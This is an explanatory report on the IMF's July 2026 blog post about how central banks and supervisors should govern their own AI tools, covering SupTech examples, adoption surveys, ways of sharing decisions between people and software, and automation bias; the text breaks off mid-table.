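# The IMF's July 2026 recommendations on central banks' own use and governance of AI

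## What the IMF published in July 2026 and what status it has

On 23 July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published Tobias Adrian's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a blog post about what central banks and financial supervisors should do as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through finance. Adrian was then the head of the IMF department that monitors banks and markets. Most of the post is about AI used by banks, investment funds and their suppliers. A smaller part is about the AI that central banks and supervisors use themselves, and how far they should let it replace human judgment.

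The IMF, an organisation of 191 countries, monitors its members' economic and financial policies, advises on them, lends to countries in crisis and trains officials. A central bank, such as the US Federal Reserve or the Reserve Bank of India, issues a country's money, sets short-term interest rates and usually runs or oversees the main payment systems. A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks, insurers, funds and other financial companies (its "regulated firms") are sound and follow the rules. In many countries, including India, the central bank is also the banking supervisor, and Adrian addresses central banks and supervisors together.

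Machine learning is a set of methods that let software find patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, software trained on several years of ordinary trades can flag a new one that looks out of place. Generative AI covers models that produce text, code or images, including the large language models behind chatbots. SupTech (supervisory technology) is the software that supervisors use in their own work, and much of it is now AI. Adrian mentions authorities that search derivatives data for anomalies and others that use language software to process consumer complaints.

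### What Adrian argues

Adrian opens with three priorities for authorities. The first is to strengthen oversight and governance of AI in trading, lending and SupTech. The second is to get a better view of where firms use AI, which suppliers they depend on, and whether their trading strategies move prices in step. The third is to cooperate more across borders on cyber defence and on operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through a failure or an attack. The word "SupTech" is the list's only reference to central banks' own AI.

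The first of four areas is trading and lending. Adrian expects AI to do mostly good in calm markets. It can make assets easier to buy and sell, cut costs and move news into prices faster, and it can give lenders better fraud detection and more data for judging borrowers. The concern is that in a stressed market, many models relying on similar signals could sell at once, and the falling prices could trigger more selling. Adrian cites IMF analysis that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, and suggests that a future flash crash (a violent price fall within minutes) may come less from a coding error than from many systems reacting to the same news in parallel. Authorities could then have trouble working out what happened, since even sophisticated firms can struggle to explain what their own AI strategy did. This is more a forecast than a report of damage,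 and Adrian calls AI's effect on trading so far evolutionary.

Many AI applications run on infrastructure from a few cloud, data or model providers. A bank knows its own contracts, but it can't easily tell how many other banks would also be disrupted if a provider failed. Adrian also warns authorities that they may help create the concentration they are worried about if their rules favour a short list of approved suppliers or nudge firms toward the same tools.

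The passage on supervision covers the authorities' own tools, known as SupTech. These can make supervision faster and broader, but they also bring model risk, the danger of a loss or a bad decision because a model is wrong or misused. Adrian particularly fears that staff who rely on automated output will have blind spots in a crisis, when the system is likely to perform worst. People who can judge such tools are scarce, especially in emerging markets.

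The last area is cyber threats. Generative AI makes phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) more convincing and shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. Adrian therefore treats cyber defence as a matter of financial stability.

### The recommendations, sorted by whose AI they concern

The table lists all of Adrian's recommendations, but Adrian did not sort them into the two columns. A stress test, mentioned in the first row, is a calculation of how firms would fare in an imagined crisis.

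| Area | AI that central banks and supervisors use themselves | AI in regulated firms, markets and their suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading and lending | None | Monitor AI-driven strategies more closely; map correlation risks; make stress tests capture the speed, scale and interactions of AI decisions; collect better data on AI adoption, model dependencies and market exposures; seek more transparency about how firms use key models, with safeguards against model risk |
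| Infrastructure | None | Map AI dependencies across the whole system; set minimum resilience standards for key providers; plan for outages that hit many firms at once; weigh the comfort of known suppliers against the risk of concentration |
| Supervision | Let AI augment supervisory judgment, not replace it; put robust governance in place; require explainability; keep human oversight; invest in supervisory capacity, including the skill to assess complex AI; consider help from specialised outside institutions | None separate from the left-hand column |
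| Cyber threats | Invest in defensive AI within clear guardrails | Strengthen expectations for cyber resilience; run system-wide exercises with AI-enabled scenarios; share more information on threats and defences |

The left column has seven items and the right has twelve, but three of the seven could fit in either column. The skills to assess complex AI and outside specialists are as useful for examining a bank's credit model as for checking a supervisor's own software. Defensive AI could mean the central bank's own security tools or the financial sector's (Adrian doesn't specify, though the post does cite a survey of central banks on the subject). Without those three, the left column has four items: augmentation, governance, explainability and human oversight. Splitting or merging items could change the totals, but it's hard to see how the left column would end up longer.

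Those four take up two sentences of the post. In the first, Adrian reports that several authorities have already adopted the principle that AI should augment supervisory judgment, so this principle partly describes existing practice. In the second, Adrian writes that policy frameworks "will need" the other three. In this report, explainability means how far someone can state the reasons for a model's output in a form that people can check. Human oversight means that a named person can understand, question and overrule the tool's output. Adrian defines neither term, gives no dates or thresholds, and provides no sample rule for central banks to copy.

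International cooperation, the third of the opening priorities, also gets little detail. Adrian mentions work by the Group of Seven and ends by urging policymakers to act collectively, but none of the specific recommendations sets out a step for countries to take together.

A bigger gap is that the post leaves out everything a central bank does besides supervision and cyber defence, including economic forecasting, official statistics and decisions on interest rates. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, the Basel institution that serves central banks, attributes central banks' interest in AI to its potential to support a wide range of their activities. If a central bank's economists let a language model draft the inflation forecast that goes to the rate-setting committee, for example, nothing in the post, read literally, covers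 them. It would be sensible to apply the augment-don't-replace principle there too, but this would extend Adrian's advice, which is about supervisors.

### "Policies need to catch up"

The most quotable sentence in the post, "Policies need to catch up", is about policies for overseeing financial firms' use of AI, not central banks' own. It appears in the passage on trading and lending, right after the point about strategies that firms can't explain, and the sentences after it are about monitoring AI-driven trading and improving stress tests.

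The trade publication Central Banking gave the phrase a different meaning in *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*, which opens with a warning from Adrian that central banks' AI policies are out of date. That is defensible, because central banks are among the authorities whose market monitoring Adrian wants to see improved. But most readers would take "central banks' AI policies" to mean the rules a central bank sets for its own staff and software, and Adrian doesn't say those are out of date. He is milder on that subject and credits some authorities with already having a clear principle.

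### A signed post binds nobody

The IMF's blog publishes the views of its staff and officials. The IMF (2024) notes that these views do not necessarily represent its own or those of its Executive Board. The Board's directors act for the member countries and oversee the IMF's daily business. No member country has voted on Adrian's advice or promised to follow it.

Other IMF documents have higher status. A decision of the Board can create duties. In 2010, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*, the Board made regular assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors were large enough to affect other countries. The Board also discusses country reports and the main reports of financial-sector assessments. The IMF's flagship publication on markets, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, has somewhat higher status than a blog post.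 Executive Directors discussed the April edition (2026) and commented on it before publication, but it still carries a notice that the views are those of the staff.

Any weight the post carries comes largely from its author's job. In July Adrian was Financial Counsellor and Director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department. According to the IMF's official biography, *Tobias Adrian* (2025), the job included leading the IMF's work on financial-sector surveillance and regulation, and overseeing the help it gives countries with supervision and central banking. So he was in charge of much of the staff who could take the post's advice to central banks.

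Lawder had reported for Reuters on 8 June that Adrian would step down on 31 August, so his post appeared less than six weeks before he left the job. On 24 September the IMF (2026) announced that Kristalina Georgieva, its managing director, intended to appoint Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank (ECB) to the position from 4 January 2027. It is not known whether Schnabel will take an interest in central banks' own use of AI. Adrian seems to have kept some tie to the IMF, since the summary of Jeffery's (2026) interview, *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, published on 26 November, describes him as an "IMF adviser".

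### How the IMF can press the advice

Adrian says the IMF can help through surveillance, financial-sector assessments and capacity development. None of them forces a central bank to change how it uses AI, but some are harder to ignore than others.

Surveillance is the IMF's regular review of each member under Article IV of its founding treaty. According to the IMF's *Factual Statements*, its economists visit a country, usually once a year, to collect data and talk to government and central bank officials, and then send a report to the Board. Surveillance is the most frequent and the broadest of the three channels, so a question about who approves a supervisor's anomaly detector would have to compete for attention with the budget deficit and the exchange rate.

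Financial-sector assessments, which the IMF started in 1999, go deeper. They examine how resilient a country's financial sector is, how good its supervision is and how well it could manage a crisis. Economies with systemically important financial sectors must undergo one every five or ten years, and for everyone else it is voluntary, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)*. At the end of the last visit, the team gives the authorities its recommendations in a confidential document. A separate report goes to the Board. The IMF presumes that the country will agree to publish this report, but the country may refuse. Even countries that must undergo an assessment don't have to follow its recommendations.

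This channel looks like the best fit for Adrian's advice, because the assessors examine the authorities as well as the banks. For example, the IMF's *Euro Area Publication of Financial Sector Assessment Program Documentation Technical Note* (2025) reviews work on cyber risk and operational resilience by the ECB's banking supervisors and by the joint team that oversees technology suppliers under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Such a review could easily be extended to how the ECB governs its own SupTech, but the IMF doesn't seem to do this routinely. Its outline of the 2025 round of assessments lists cyber risk as a topic for Canada, the euro area, France, India and Switzerland, but doesn't list AI for any economy. The channel is also slow, because economies on the five-year cycle that were assessed in that round won't be due again until about 2030.

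Capacity development means technical assistance and training. The IMF calls it demand-driven in *What We Do*, so a central bank has to want it. This limits how far the IMF can use it to pressure central banks, but capacity development suits the problem Adrian describes in emerging markets, a shortage of people who understand the tools.

Adrian's list does not include lending, which is how the IMF can attach conditions to money. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) says the IMF will offer countries financial support "when necessary" during the AI transition, but within its core macroeconomic mandate. A loan condition about explainable SupTech therefore seems very unlikely.

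The IMF's advice may also not be fully frank. In May 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cited 2011 and 2014 findings by the IMF's own Independent Evaluation Office that staff tended to soften their reviews of larger economies and that career incentives favoured conformity over candour. If that still holds, the mildest advice would go to central banks such as the Federal Reserve and the ECB, which Adrian names as users of SupTech.

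Two IMF reviews may change some of this. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* describes a comprehensive review of surveillance, due before the IMF's October 2026 meetings, with AI among the emerging policy areas at issue. According to the IMF's work programme for financial year 2027, that review is to set priorities for five years and propose principles for when the IMF should get involved in non-traditional areas. The Board also planned to conclude a separate review of the assessment programme. These decisions will probably have more influence than the post on whether an IMF team ever asks a central bank about its own AI.

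### Where the post falls in the IMF's writing on AI

By July 2026, the IMF had been publishing on AI for more than two years, mostly about jobs, markets and cyberattacks. The main texts up to October 2026 are as follows.

- January 2024: a staff discussion note on generative AI and the future of work, which Georgieva still cites for the estimate that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide have some exposure to AI.
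- October 2024: a chapter on AI in capital markets in the *Global Financial Stability Report*.
- April 2026: Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global economic and financial implications of Artificial Intelligence*, drew lessons from a scenario-planning exercise.
- April 2026: the IMF included boxes on the financing of data centres and the balance sheets of the largest cloud companies in that spring's *Global Financial Stability Report*.
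- May and June 2026: two texts on AI and cyberattacks, the first of which made the general press, as in Dawn's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI cyber threats* (2026).
- 13 July 2026: a departmental paper on AI in sub-Saharan Africa.
- 23 July 2026: Adrian's post.
- 13 October 2026: Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, put an AI-driven market correction first among three growing risks.
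- 15 October 2026: Georgieva urged countries to preserve financial stability, encourage adoption and support workers, and told central banks to watch what AI does to inflation.

The IMF returned to the subject of financial markets in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), whose two analytical chapters cover hedge funds and tokenization, the practice of issuing financial assets as digital tokens.

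## What central banks and supervisors already do with AI

Central banks and supervisors use AI for three kinds of work. One is supervision, for example searching thousands of documents for signs of trouble at a bank. Another is the rest of their internal work, which includes forecasting inflation, compiling statistics, watching over payment systems, drafting memos and writing code. They also use AI to protect their own systems against attack. As mentioned earlier, Adrian covers only supervision and cyber defence. (A tool that a central bank builds for commercial banks to run, such as India's MuleHunter.AI for spotting accounts that move stolen money, doesn't really belong to any of the three.)

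Adrian gives two supervisory examples, anomaly detection and language processing. He doesn't name the systems or say how well they work, but there is some published evidence on both uses.

### Finding anomalies in securities and derivatives data

According to Adrian, authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan apply machine learning to data on securities (tradable assets such as shares and bonds) and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Official Statistics* (Cagala, Hees and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed account of the German work, a joint project of the Bundesbank (the German central bank) and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

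The project used four datasets that the Bundesbank collects: bank interest rates, money market trades (short-term borrowing and lending), securities holdings by sector, and investment fund holdings. The software treats each record as a point in space, with one coordinate for each item in the record, such as a price or an amount. Categories, such as currency, must first be converted into numbers. The ECB does this with the trades behind the euro short-term rate, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to the G20 group of large economies.

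The software has no definition of a correct record. It treats data as normal if they are similar to most of the other data, and as outliers if they lie unusually far from their neighbours. Cagala and colleagues distinguish global outliers, which fall outside the range of the whole data set, from local ones, which are unusual only compared with similar records. A fund that enters a holding in units where the form required thousands reports a figure a thousand times too large, which is a global outlier and easy to find. A small savings bank that reports a bond position ordinary for a large investment bank produces a local outlier, because the figure is well inside the overall range. Software can catch it only by comparing the savings bank with its peers, which is much harder.

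Isolation forests are one of several ways to score how unusual a record is. The BIS considers them particularly suitable for central banks' large, detailed data sets, and cites their use on derivatives. Suppose five banks report the price of the same bond as 98, 99, 101, 103 and 1,010, the last because of a lost decimal point. The software picks a random number between the lowest and highest prices and splits the list there. Almost the whole range lies between 103 and 1,010, so the first split isolates 1,010 more than 99% of the time. The other prices usually need several more splits. The software repeats this many times, over many columns of data, and bases each record's score on the average number of splits needed to isolate it. A low average means the record is unusual.

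Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them. Because the network was trained mostly on ordinary records, it rebuilds unusual ones less accurately, so the size of the error can serve as the score.

Someone then has to decide how high a record's score must be before a person reviews it. *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time-series outlier detection* describes a model with an adjustable threshold, so a statistics department can limit the number of flags and avoid a large increase in its workload. This is practical, but staff time then partly determines what counts as an anomaly. If a team can check only 200 records a day, for example, the record with the 201st-highest score goes through unchecked, even if it is very unusual.

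The people who check the flags are usually data quality specialists, who decide whether an entry is wrong and can go back to the firm that reported it. The Bundesbank project also fed the experts' verdicts back into the algorithm so that it could improve. Something similar happens at the ECB's Centralised Securities Database. In *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*, Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues (2022) worked there with supervised learning, which needs examples that people have already labelled as right or wrong. They note that a lack of such examples often limits the use of machine learning in data quality work. The verdicts of the staff who check flags are an obvious source.

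Cagala and colleagues compared the algorithms' flags with reporting errors that human checkers had found. Most of the algorithms detected these errors without using the checkers' labels. But the test included only errors that people had caught, so it can't show how many errors both the people and the software miss. The researchers also found unusual entries that were not necessarily wrong. They concluded that an automated process with room for human feedback matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

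An outlier may be a typing error or a real and dangerous position. Statisticians mostly look for errors and supervisors mostly for dangerous positions, but neither can tell from the score alone which they have found. All the documented cases above come from statistical work. The Bundesbank project was about data quality, the ECB database is a statistical system, and the BIS discusses isolation forests under the collection of information, not under supervision. So Adrian's first example of SupTech seems to be at least partly a tool of statistics departments, and supervisors also use those departments' data. A central bank that applied his advice only to its supervision department could easily overlook the tool.

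Portugal's central bank, Banco de Portugal, has described a platform called ALYA that uses machine learning to automate tasks in several of its core functions. ALYA won a national award for digital projects in 2023. The bank's description is too general to show whether ALYA handles securities data.

### Reading supervisory reports and complaints

Supervisors receive more text than they can read, including news stories, banks' internal files and earlier inspection reports. Adrian says the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada use natural-language processing (software that analyses ordinary text) on supervisory reports and consumer complaints to spot emerging risks. He doesn't say which of the three analyses which kind of text.

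Modern versions of this software use a neural network to turn each passage of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can sort documents by subject, estimate whether their tone is positive or negative, or detect that a subject is coming up more often. For example, an authority that usually gets two complaints a week about a certain lender's fees might get forty in one week, all worded differently. A search for the word "fee" would miss the customers who wrote that money had vanished from their account, but software that compares meanings could group most of the forty and show them to a supervisor, who would decide whether to call the lender.

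The BIS cites the ECB's Project Athena as an example of using models further trained on supervisory documents to classify texts, gauge sentiment and flag new themes. The Federal Reserve's Language Extraction Engine (LEX) searches millions of files for material that matters to supervisors. The BIS cites it as an example of a simpler technique, in which experts list key terms and the software extracts passages related to them. This technique is probably easier to check, because a supervisor can see which term brought up a passage.

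There is less evidence for these systems than for outlier detection. The BIS says that LEX shortens review times, but doesn't say by how much. It also doesn't report how often LEX or Athena misses an important passage, which would be more useful to know because a supervisor who relies on the search won't see what it left out. The authorities may not know these figures themselves. In a survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63 percent of financial authorities said they found it difficult to measure the value of their AI.

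The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM, a third system in the BIS report, is used to find borrowers whose loans are likely to lose more money than the lender has admitted. It fits neither of Adrian's methods. If the lender has set aside too little to cover the losses, supervisors can require it to set aside more. Of the named systems, ADAM comes closest to a decision that costs a particular bank money, so an error in it could do more direct harm than a missed typing error in a statistical table.

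### Forecasting, payments and office work

In the Asia-Pacific region, at least, AI is more common in economics than in supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) is a survey by the SEACEN Centre, a research and training body for central banks in the region. Of the 19 institutions that answered, 18 reported using AI for economic analysis, forecasting or policy analysis, and 12 for regulation, supervision and oversight. Nine use it to estimate current GDP before the official figures come out, which is known as nowcasting.

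Nowcasts can use sources that older models could not. The BIS describes a method that filters social media for messages about prices and sorts them by whether the writer expects higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance among the three groups measures inflation expectations before survey results are available. The BIS has also retrained open language models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers, which raised their accuracy with monetary terminology from 50–60 percent to about 90 percent.

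Central banks' work with AI in payments often aims to detect money laundering. Most banks use fixed rules for this, such as an alert for every large cash deposit, and the BIS says it is not uncommon for 95 percent or more of the alerts to be false. Criminals can also split a large sum into many small transfers across several banks, none of which sees the whole chain. In Project Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, combined encrypted transactions from many institutions and used a neural network to look for suspicious patterns among linked accounts. This approach detected up to three times as many complex laundering cases as the rules did, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. But the transactions were artificial, and a project using real ones would have to deal with data protection laws and the lack of common data standards.

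Much of the remaining use is ordinary office work. One institution in the SEACEN Centre survey has approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for all departments, and another says that summaries of research, meeting minutes and work plans have freed staff for more valuable tasks. In Central Banking's *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management*, 39.6 percent of 48 central bank risk departments said they don't use AI. The others mostly use it for research, drafting and transcription. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50 percent higher than in 2023 and 2024.

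Seven of the 19 institutions in the SEACEN Centre survey use AI to strengthen their own cybersecurity. Adrian cites a BIS survey in which most central banks were adopting or planning to adopt generative AI for cyber defence.

### How many authorities use AI

People often cite two other surveys besides those from the SEACEN Centre and Cambridge, and the results look contradictory. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) draws on the publication's yearly survey of supervisory authorities. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* comes from a London think tank that follows central banks and public investors.

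| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEACEN Centre | Published January 2026 | 19 of 33 central banks and monetary authorities in and around the Asia-Pacific region | Active use of AI tools, including pilots and small departmental applications | 89% use AI |
| Central Banking | 2026 | 35 supervisory authorities | Any use of AI for supervision | 74% use AI |
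| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 central banks and other financial authorities worldwide | The authority's own rating of its stage of adoption | 8% very limited or none, 40% exploring, 33% piloting, 18% scaling up, 2% transforming |
| OMFIF | 2025 | Central banks, about managing their reserves (number not stated) | Whether AI supports operations in a meaningful way | 61% say not yet |

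Surveys disagree about how many authorities use AI mostly because they define use differently. In the Cambridge survey, 92 percent of authorities are at least exploring AI, 52 percent are running pilots or have gone further, and about a fifth have moved past pilots. The SEACEN Centre's figure of 89 percent is closer in meaning to the 92 than to the 52, because its survey included exploratory projects and defined AI broadly enough to cover rule-based expert systems, a decades-old technology. Its respondents may also have been unsure what to count, since 18 institutions reported using AI for economic analysis but only 17 said they actively use AI at all.

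OMFIF asked a much stricter question than the SEACEN Centre, and asked it about reserve management, which is the investment of a country's foreign currency and gold. Most reserve managers experimenting with AI use it for low-risk tasks such as scanning market news, and keep it away from decisions with financial or political consequences. A central bank whose economists have an AI forecasting model could truthfully tell the SEACEN Centre that it uses AI and tell OMFIF that AI doesn't yet support its reserve management in a meaningful way. The 61 percent is therefore weak evidence about supervision, and it shouldn't be used to describe central banks' core work in general.

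The results also depend on which institutions replied. All four surveys were voluntary, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. In the Centre's sample, 33 percent of authorities in advanced economies had gone beyond pilots, compared with 10 percent in emerging and developing economies. The latter group supplied 79 of the 130 responses, so a sample with a larger share of advanced economies would have produced a higher overall figure.

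The share of supervisory authorities using AI has tripled in a year, from 24.2 percent in Central Banking's 2025 survey. Some of the rise may be due to a change in who answered, since moving just one of 35 authorities shifts the result by almost three percentage points, but that can't explain most of it. A likelier explanation is that many supervisors got access to a chat assistant. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* says the most common uses are summarising and preparing documents, and only 45.7 percent of respondents use AI to analyse data. That last figure is a better guide to how many authorities might have something like the anomaly detection Adrian describes, though it could include authorities where a supervisor asks a chatbot to explain a spreadsheet.

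### Pilots and tools in daily use

In a pilot, a few people test a tool, often on limited or artificial data, and can keep working if it fails. A tool is in routine use once staff depend on it for their ordinary work. The over-reliance that Adrian worries about is mainly a risk with tools in routine use.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked authorities about 28 specific uses and separated full deployment from pilots and tools still in development. No use was fully deployed at more than about 10 percent of the authorities to which it applied. These are the figures for the uses closest to those Adrian mentions.

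| Use | Authorities to which it applied | Full deployment | Pilot or development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market surveillance and detection of misconduct | 74 | 7 | 16 |
| Supervision and inspection processes | 108 | 5 | 21 |
| Handling of complaints | 103 | 8 | 13 |
| Monitoring of risks to the whole financial system | 107 | 4 | 17 |

Pilots outnumber finished tools in every row, by about four to one for supervision and inspection. The authorities that Adrian names are therefore among a small group of early users, if their systems are in routine use at all. The BIS describes LEX and ADAM as working tools but doesn't say how many supervisors use them or how often.

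Several of the best-known projects are still experiments. By October 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub had started nine projects with AI, and only one was complete. That project, Ellipse, matched names in news stories with firms on supervisors' watchlists. Those still under way included Project AISE, an assistant for inspectors visiting a bank, and Raven, which reads banks' cybersecurity documents and answers questions such as whether a bank has a policy on reporting data breaches. Aurora's results are impressive, but they also come from an experiment and don't show what payment overseers already achieve.

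The SEACEN Centre survey shows that "active use" of AI can be very limited. One institution says that only its IT department formally uses AI, as a coding assistant. Another says that most of its departments know about AI but don't use it in their routine work. Five institutions had no budget for AI, and six more spent less than 5 percent of their technology budget on it.

Some authorities are also trying AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one, before older AI tools are well established. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 28 percent of authorities were at least piloting agents, compared with 52 percent for generative AI and 53 percent for conventional machine learning.

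In the same report, World Bank staff write that many employees of financial authorities in emerging and developing economies were using generative AI to draft and summarise in mid-2025. Only a limited number of authorities used AI for core supervisory tasks, and all of those were at an early stage or running tests. The authorities with more advanced generative tools, for example to analyse complaints, had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years.

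## AI as an aid to supervisory judgment, not a replacement

Supervisors often have to make decisions that no rule settles, such as whether a bank is understating its loan losses, whether to send inspectors, or whether to demand more capital. AI aids their judgment when it gives them more or better information, but replaces it when its output determines the decision, even if a person still signs off.

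Adrian doesn't say how the authorities that have adopted the principle tell an aid from a replacement. His concern about blind spots is a good reason to worry about relying on a tool in a crisis, but a weaker reason to worry about it in an ordinary week.

### Four ways to divide the work

People and software can share a decision in at least four ways. Adrian doesn't discuss them, so the last column of the table is an interpretation of the principle.

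| Arrangement | What the person does | Example | Does the principle allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Makes the decision, with the AI's output as one input | An inspector reads a risk score alongside the bank's accounts and decides whether to visit | Yes |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each decision the AI proposes | Software picks the banks to inspect and a manager signs the list | Yes, if the manager considers each bank and sometimes says no |
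| Monitoring | Watches the AI act and can stop it | Software asks banks for missing data and a supervisor can halt it | Only for steps that need little judgment |
| Autonomy | Sets the goal and perhaps reviews results later | Software raises a bank's capital requirement | No, if the step needs judgment |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor and handle exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set objectives and review overall performance. But Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, use "in the loop" for people who make decisions based on AI recommendations, so the AI's role is closer to giving advice. A policy that only requires a human in the loop therefore doesn't specify whether the person or the AI makes the judgment.

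AI can produce advice very quickly. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) cites a Bank of Canada estimate that 25 percent US tariffs would reduce GDP by 6 percent. The Chinese AI DeepSeek built its own model in 12 seconds and estimated a fall of 4 percent, with a range from 1 to 8 percent. This gives an economist a quick second opinion, but the economist still has to decide which estimate to believe.

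A single tool can also fall under two arrangements at once. An anomaly detector is advisory for the records it flags, because a person looks at them, but effectively autonomous for the rest, which nobody checks. I think this is the easiest way for an authority to break the principle without noticing.

How much human involvement a task needs should depend on what happens if the AI gets it wrong. The OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, takes this view in a framework for examining banks' own AI. It points out that a simple agent with permission to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The same reasoning would let a central bank leave duplicate records to software while insisting that a person decide whether a lender has set aside enough for bad loans. (The framework was itself partly AI's work: a footnote discloses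 that the OCC prepared it with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.)

An authority may also give AI a larger role without deciding to. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect AI to take over increasingly high-level functions "by stealth", even at authorities that prefer to be conservative, because it is cheap and performs well. For example, a manager who has agreed with the software's inspection list for two years will probably read the next one less carefully.

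### Do tools fail most under stress?

Adrian doesn't spell out the argument for the principle, but it seems to rest on four premises: that tools fail most under stress, that a person can notice the failure, that the person has time to act, and that someone must be accountable for the use of public power. The last premise would apply even to a tool that never made mistakes.

Danielsson and Uthemann make the fullest case for the premise about stress. They call the problem wrong-way risk, meaning exposure that grows with the danger. Users come to trust an AI tool on simple, repetitive tasks, so they give it harder ones until they reach one it can't do. That is likely to happen in a crisis, because each crisis differs from the earlier ones in the training data. Before 2008, some of the data that would have revealed the danger didn't exist, and authorities could not legally combine much of the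 rest.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that AI's predictions of rare, extreme events can be poor or non-existent. Two of the four work at the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU financial system as a whole.

This is plausible, but both papers reason from how models learn, not from a supervisory tool's error rates in an actual crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann think it almost axiomatic that crises emerge where supervisors aren't looking, which is a criticism of people as much as of software. They claim only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over the humans who watch the financial system. So the premise is a reason not to leave a crisis to the tool, but it doesn't show that a person would do better. It is also weak for routine work, such as checking the quarterly returns of several hundred small banks,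 where past examples are plentiful.

### Can a person notice the failure?

Automation bias is the main reason for doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A supervisor makes the first kind by opening an investigation because of a wrong flag, and the second by missing a failing bank because the tool didn't flag it.

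The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The finding about effort should worry supervisors, because agreeing with a low risk score usually takes no work, while disagreeing might take a memo and a meeting.

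*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports another experiment, which compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of automation bias, defined as following incorrect AI advice, was 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other (143 and 20 cases). In both samples, participants were significantly more likely to make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. But the experiment tested only errors of commission, so the low rates don't show how often people overlook what the AI has missed.

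Neither experiment tested bank supervisors, and the choice of participants seems to matter a lot. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all used experts on tasks from their own field. Some studies with experts and realistic tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence was much weaker.

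That is encouraging, but expertise isn't full protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, and research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but gradually returned to their old habits. My guess is that experienced supervisors would be less likely to obey a tool blindly than the experiments on online workers suggest, and more likely to ignore one that has annoyed them a few times.

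### What reviewers add, in numbers

Even a tool with a low error rate can flag mostly sound banks, because troubled banks are rare. Suppose that 10 of a country's 1,000 banks will get into trouble in the next year. A tool catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50 banks. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags, or 15 percent, are right.

Now suppose that reviewers examine every flag. They clear 80 percent of the false alarms, which leaves about 10, and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the correct flags, which leaves about 8. Of the 18 banks still flagged, 45 percent are in trouble. The reviewers have tripled the share of correct flags, but the authority now finds about 8 of the 10 troubled banks instead of 9.

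If reviewers accept every flag, the list still has 58 banks and is still 15 percent right, and the authority has paid for a safeguard that has no effect. Reviewers who dismiss every flag would be right 85 percent of the time but would catch no troubled banks. They could easily slip into dismissing flags by habit, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation.

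The table adds a version for a crisis, in which the tool catches only 5 of the 10 and wrongly flags 15 percent of the sound banks. (More than 10 banks would probably be in trouble in a real crisis, which would raise the share of correct flags, but a fixed number makes the comparison easier.)

| Situation | Banks on the list | Of these, in trouble | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
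| Normal year, reviewers accept everything | 58.5 | 9 | 15% |
| Normal year, reviewers check | 18 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Crisis, reviewers accept everything | 153.5 | 5 | 3% |
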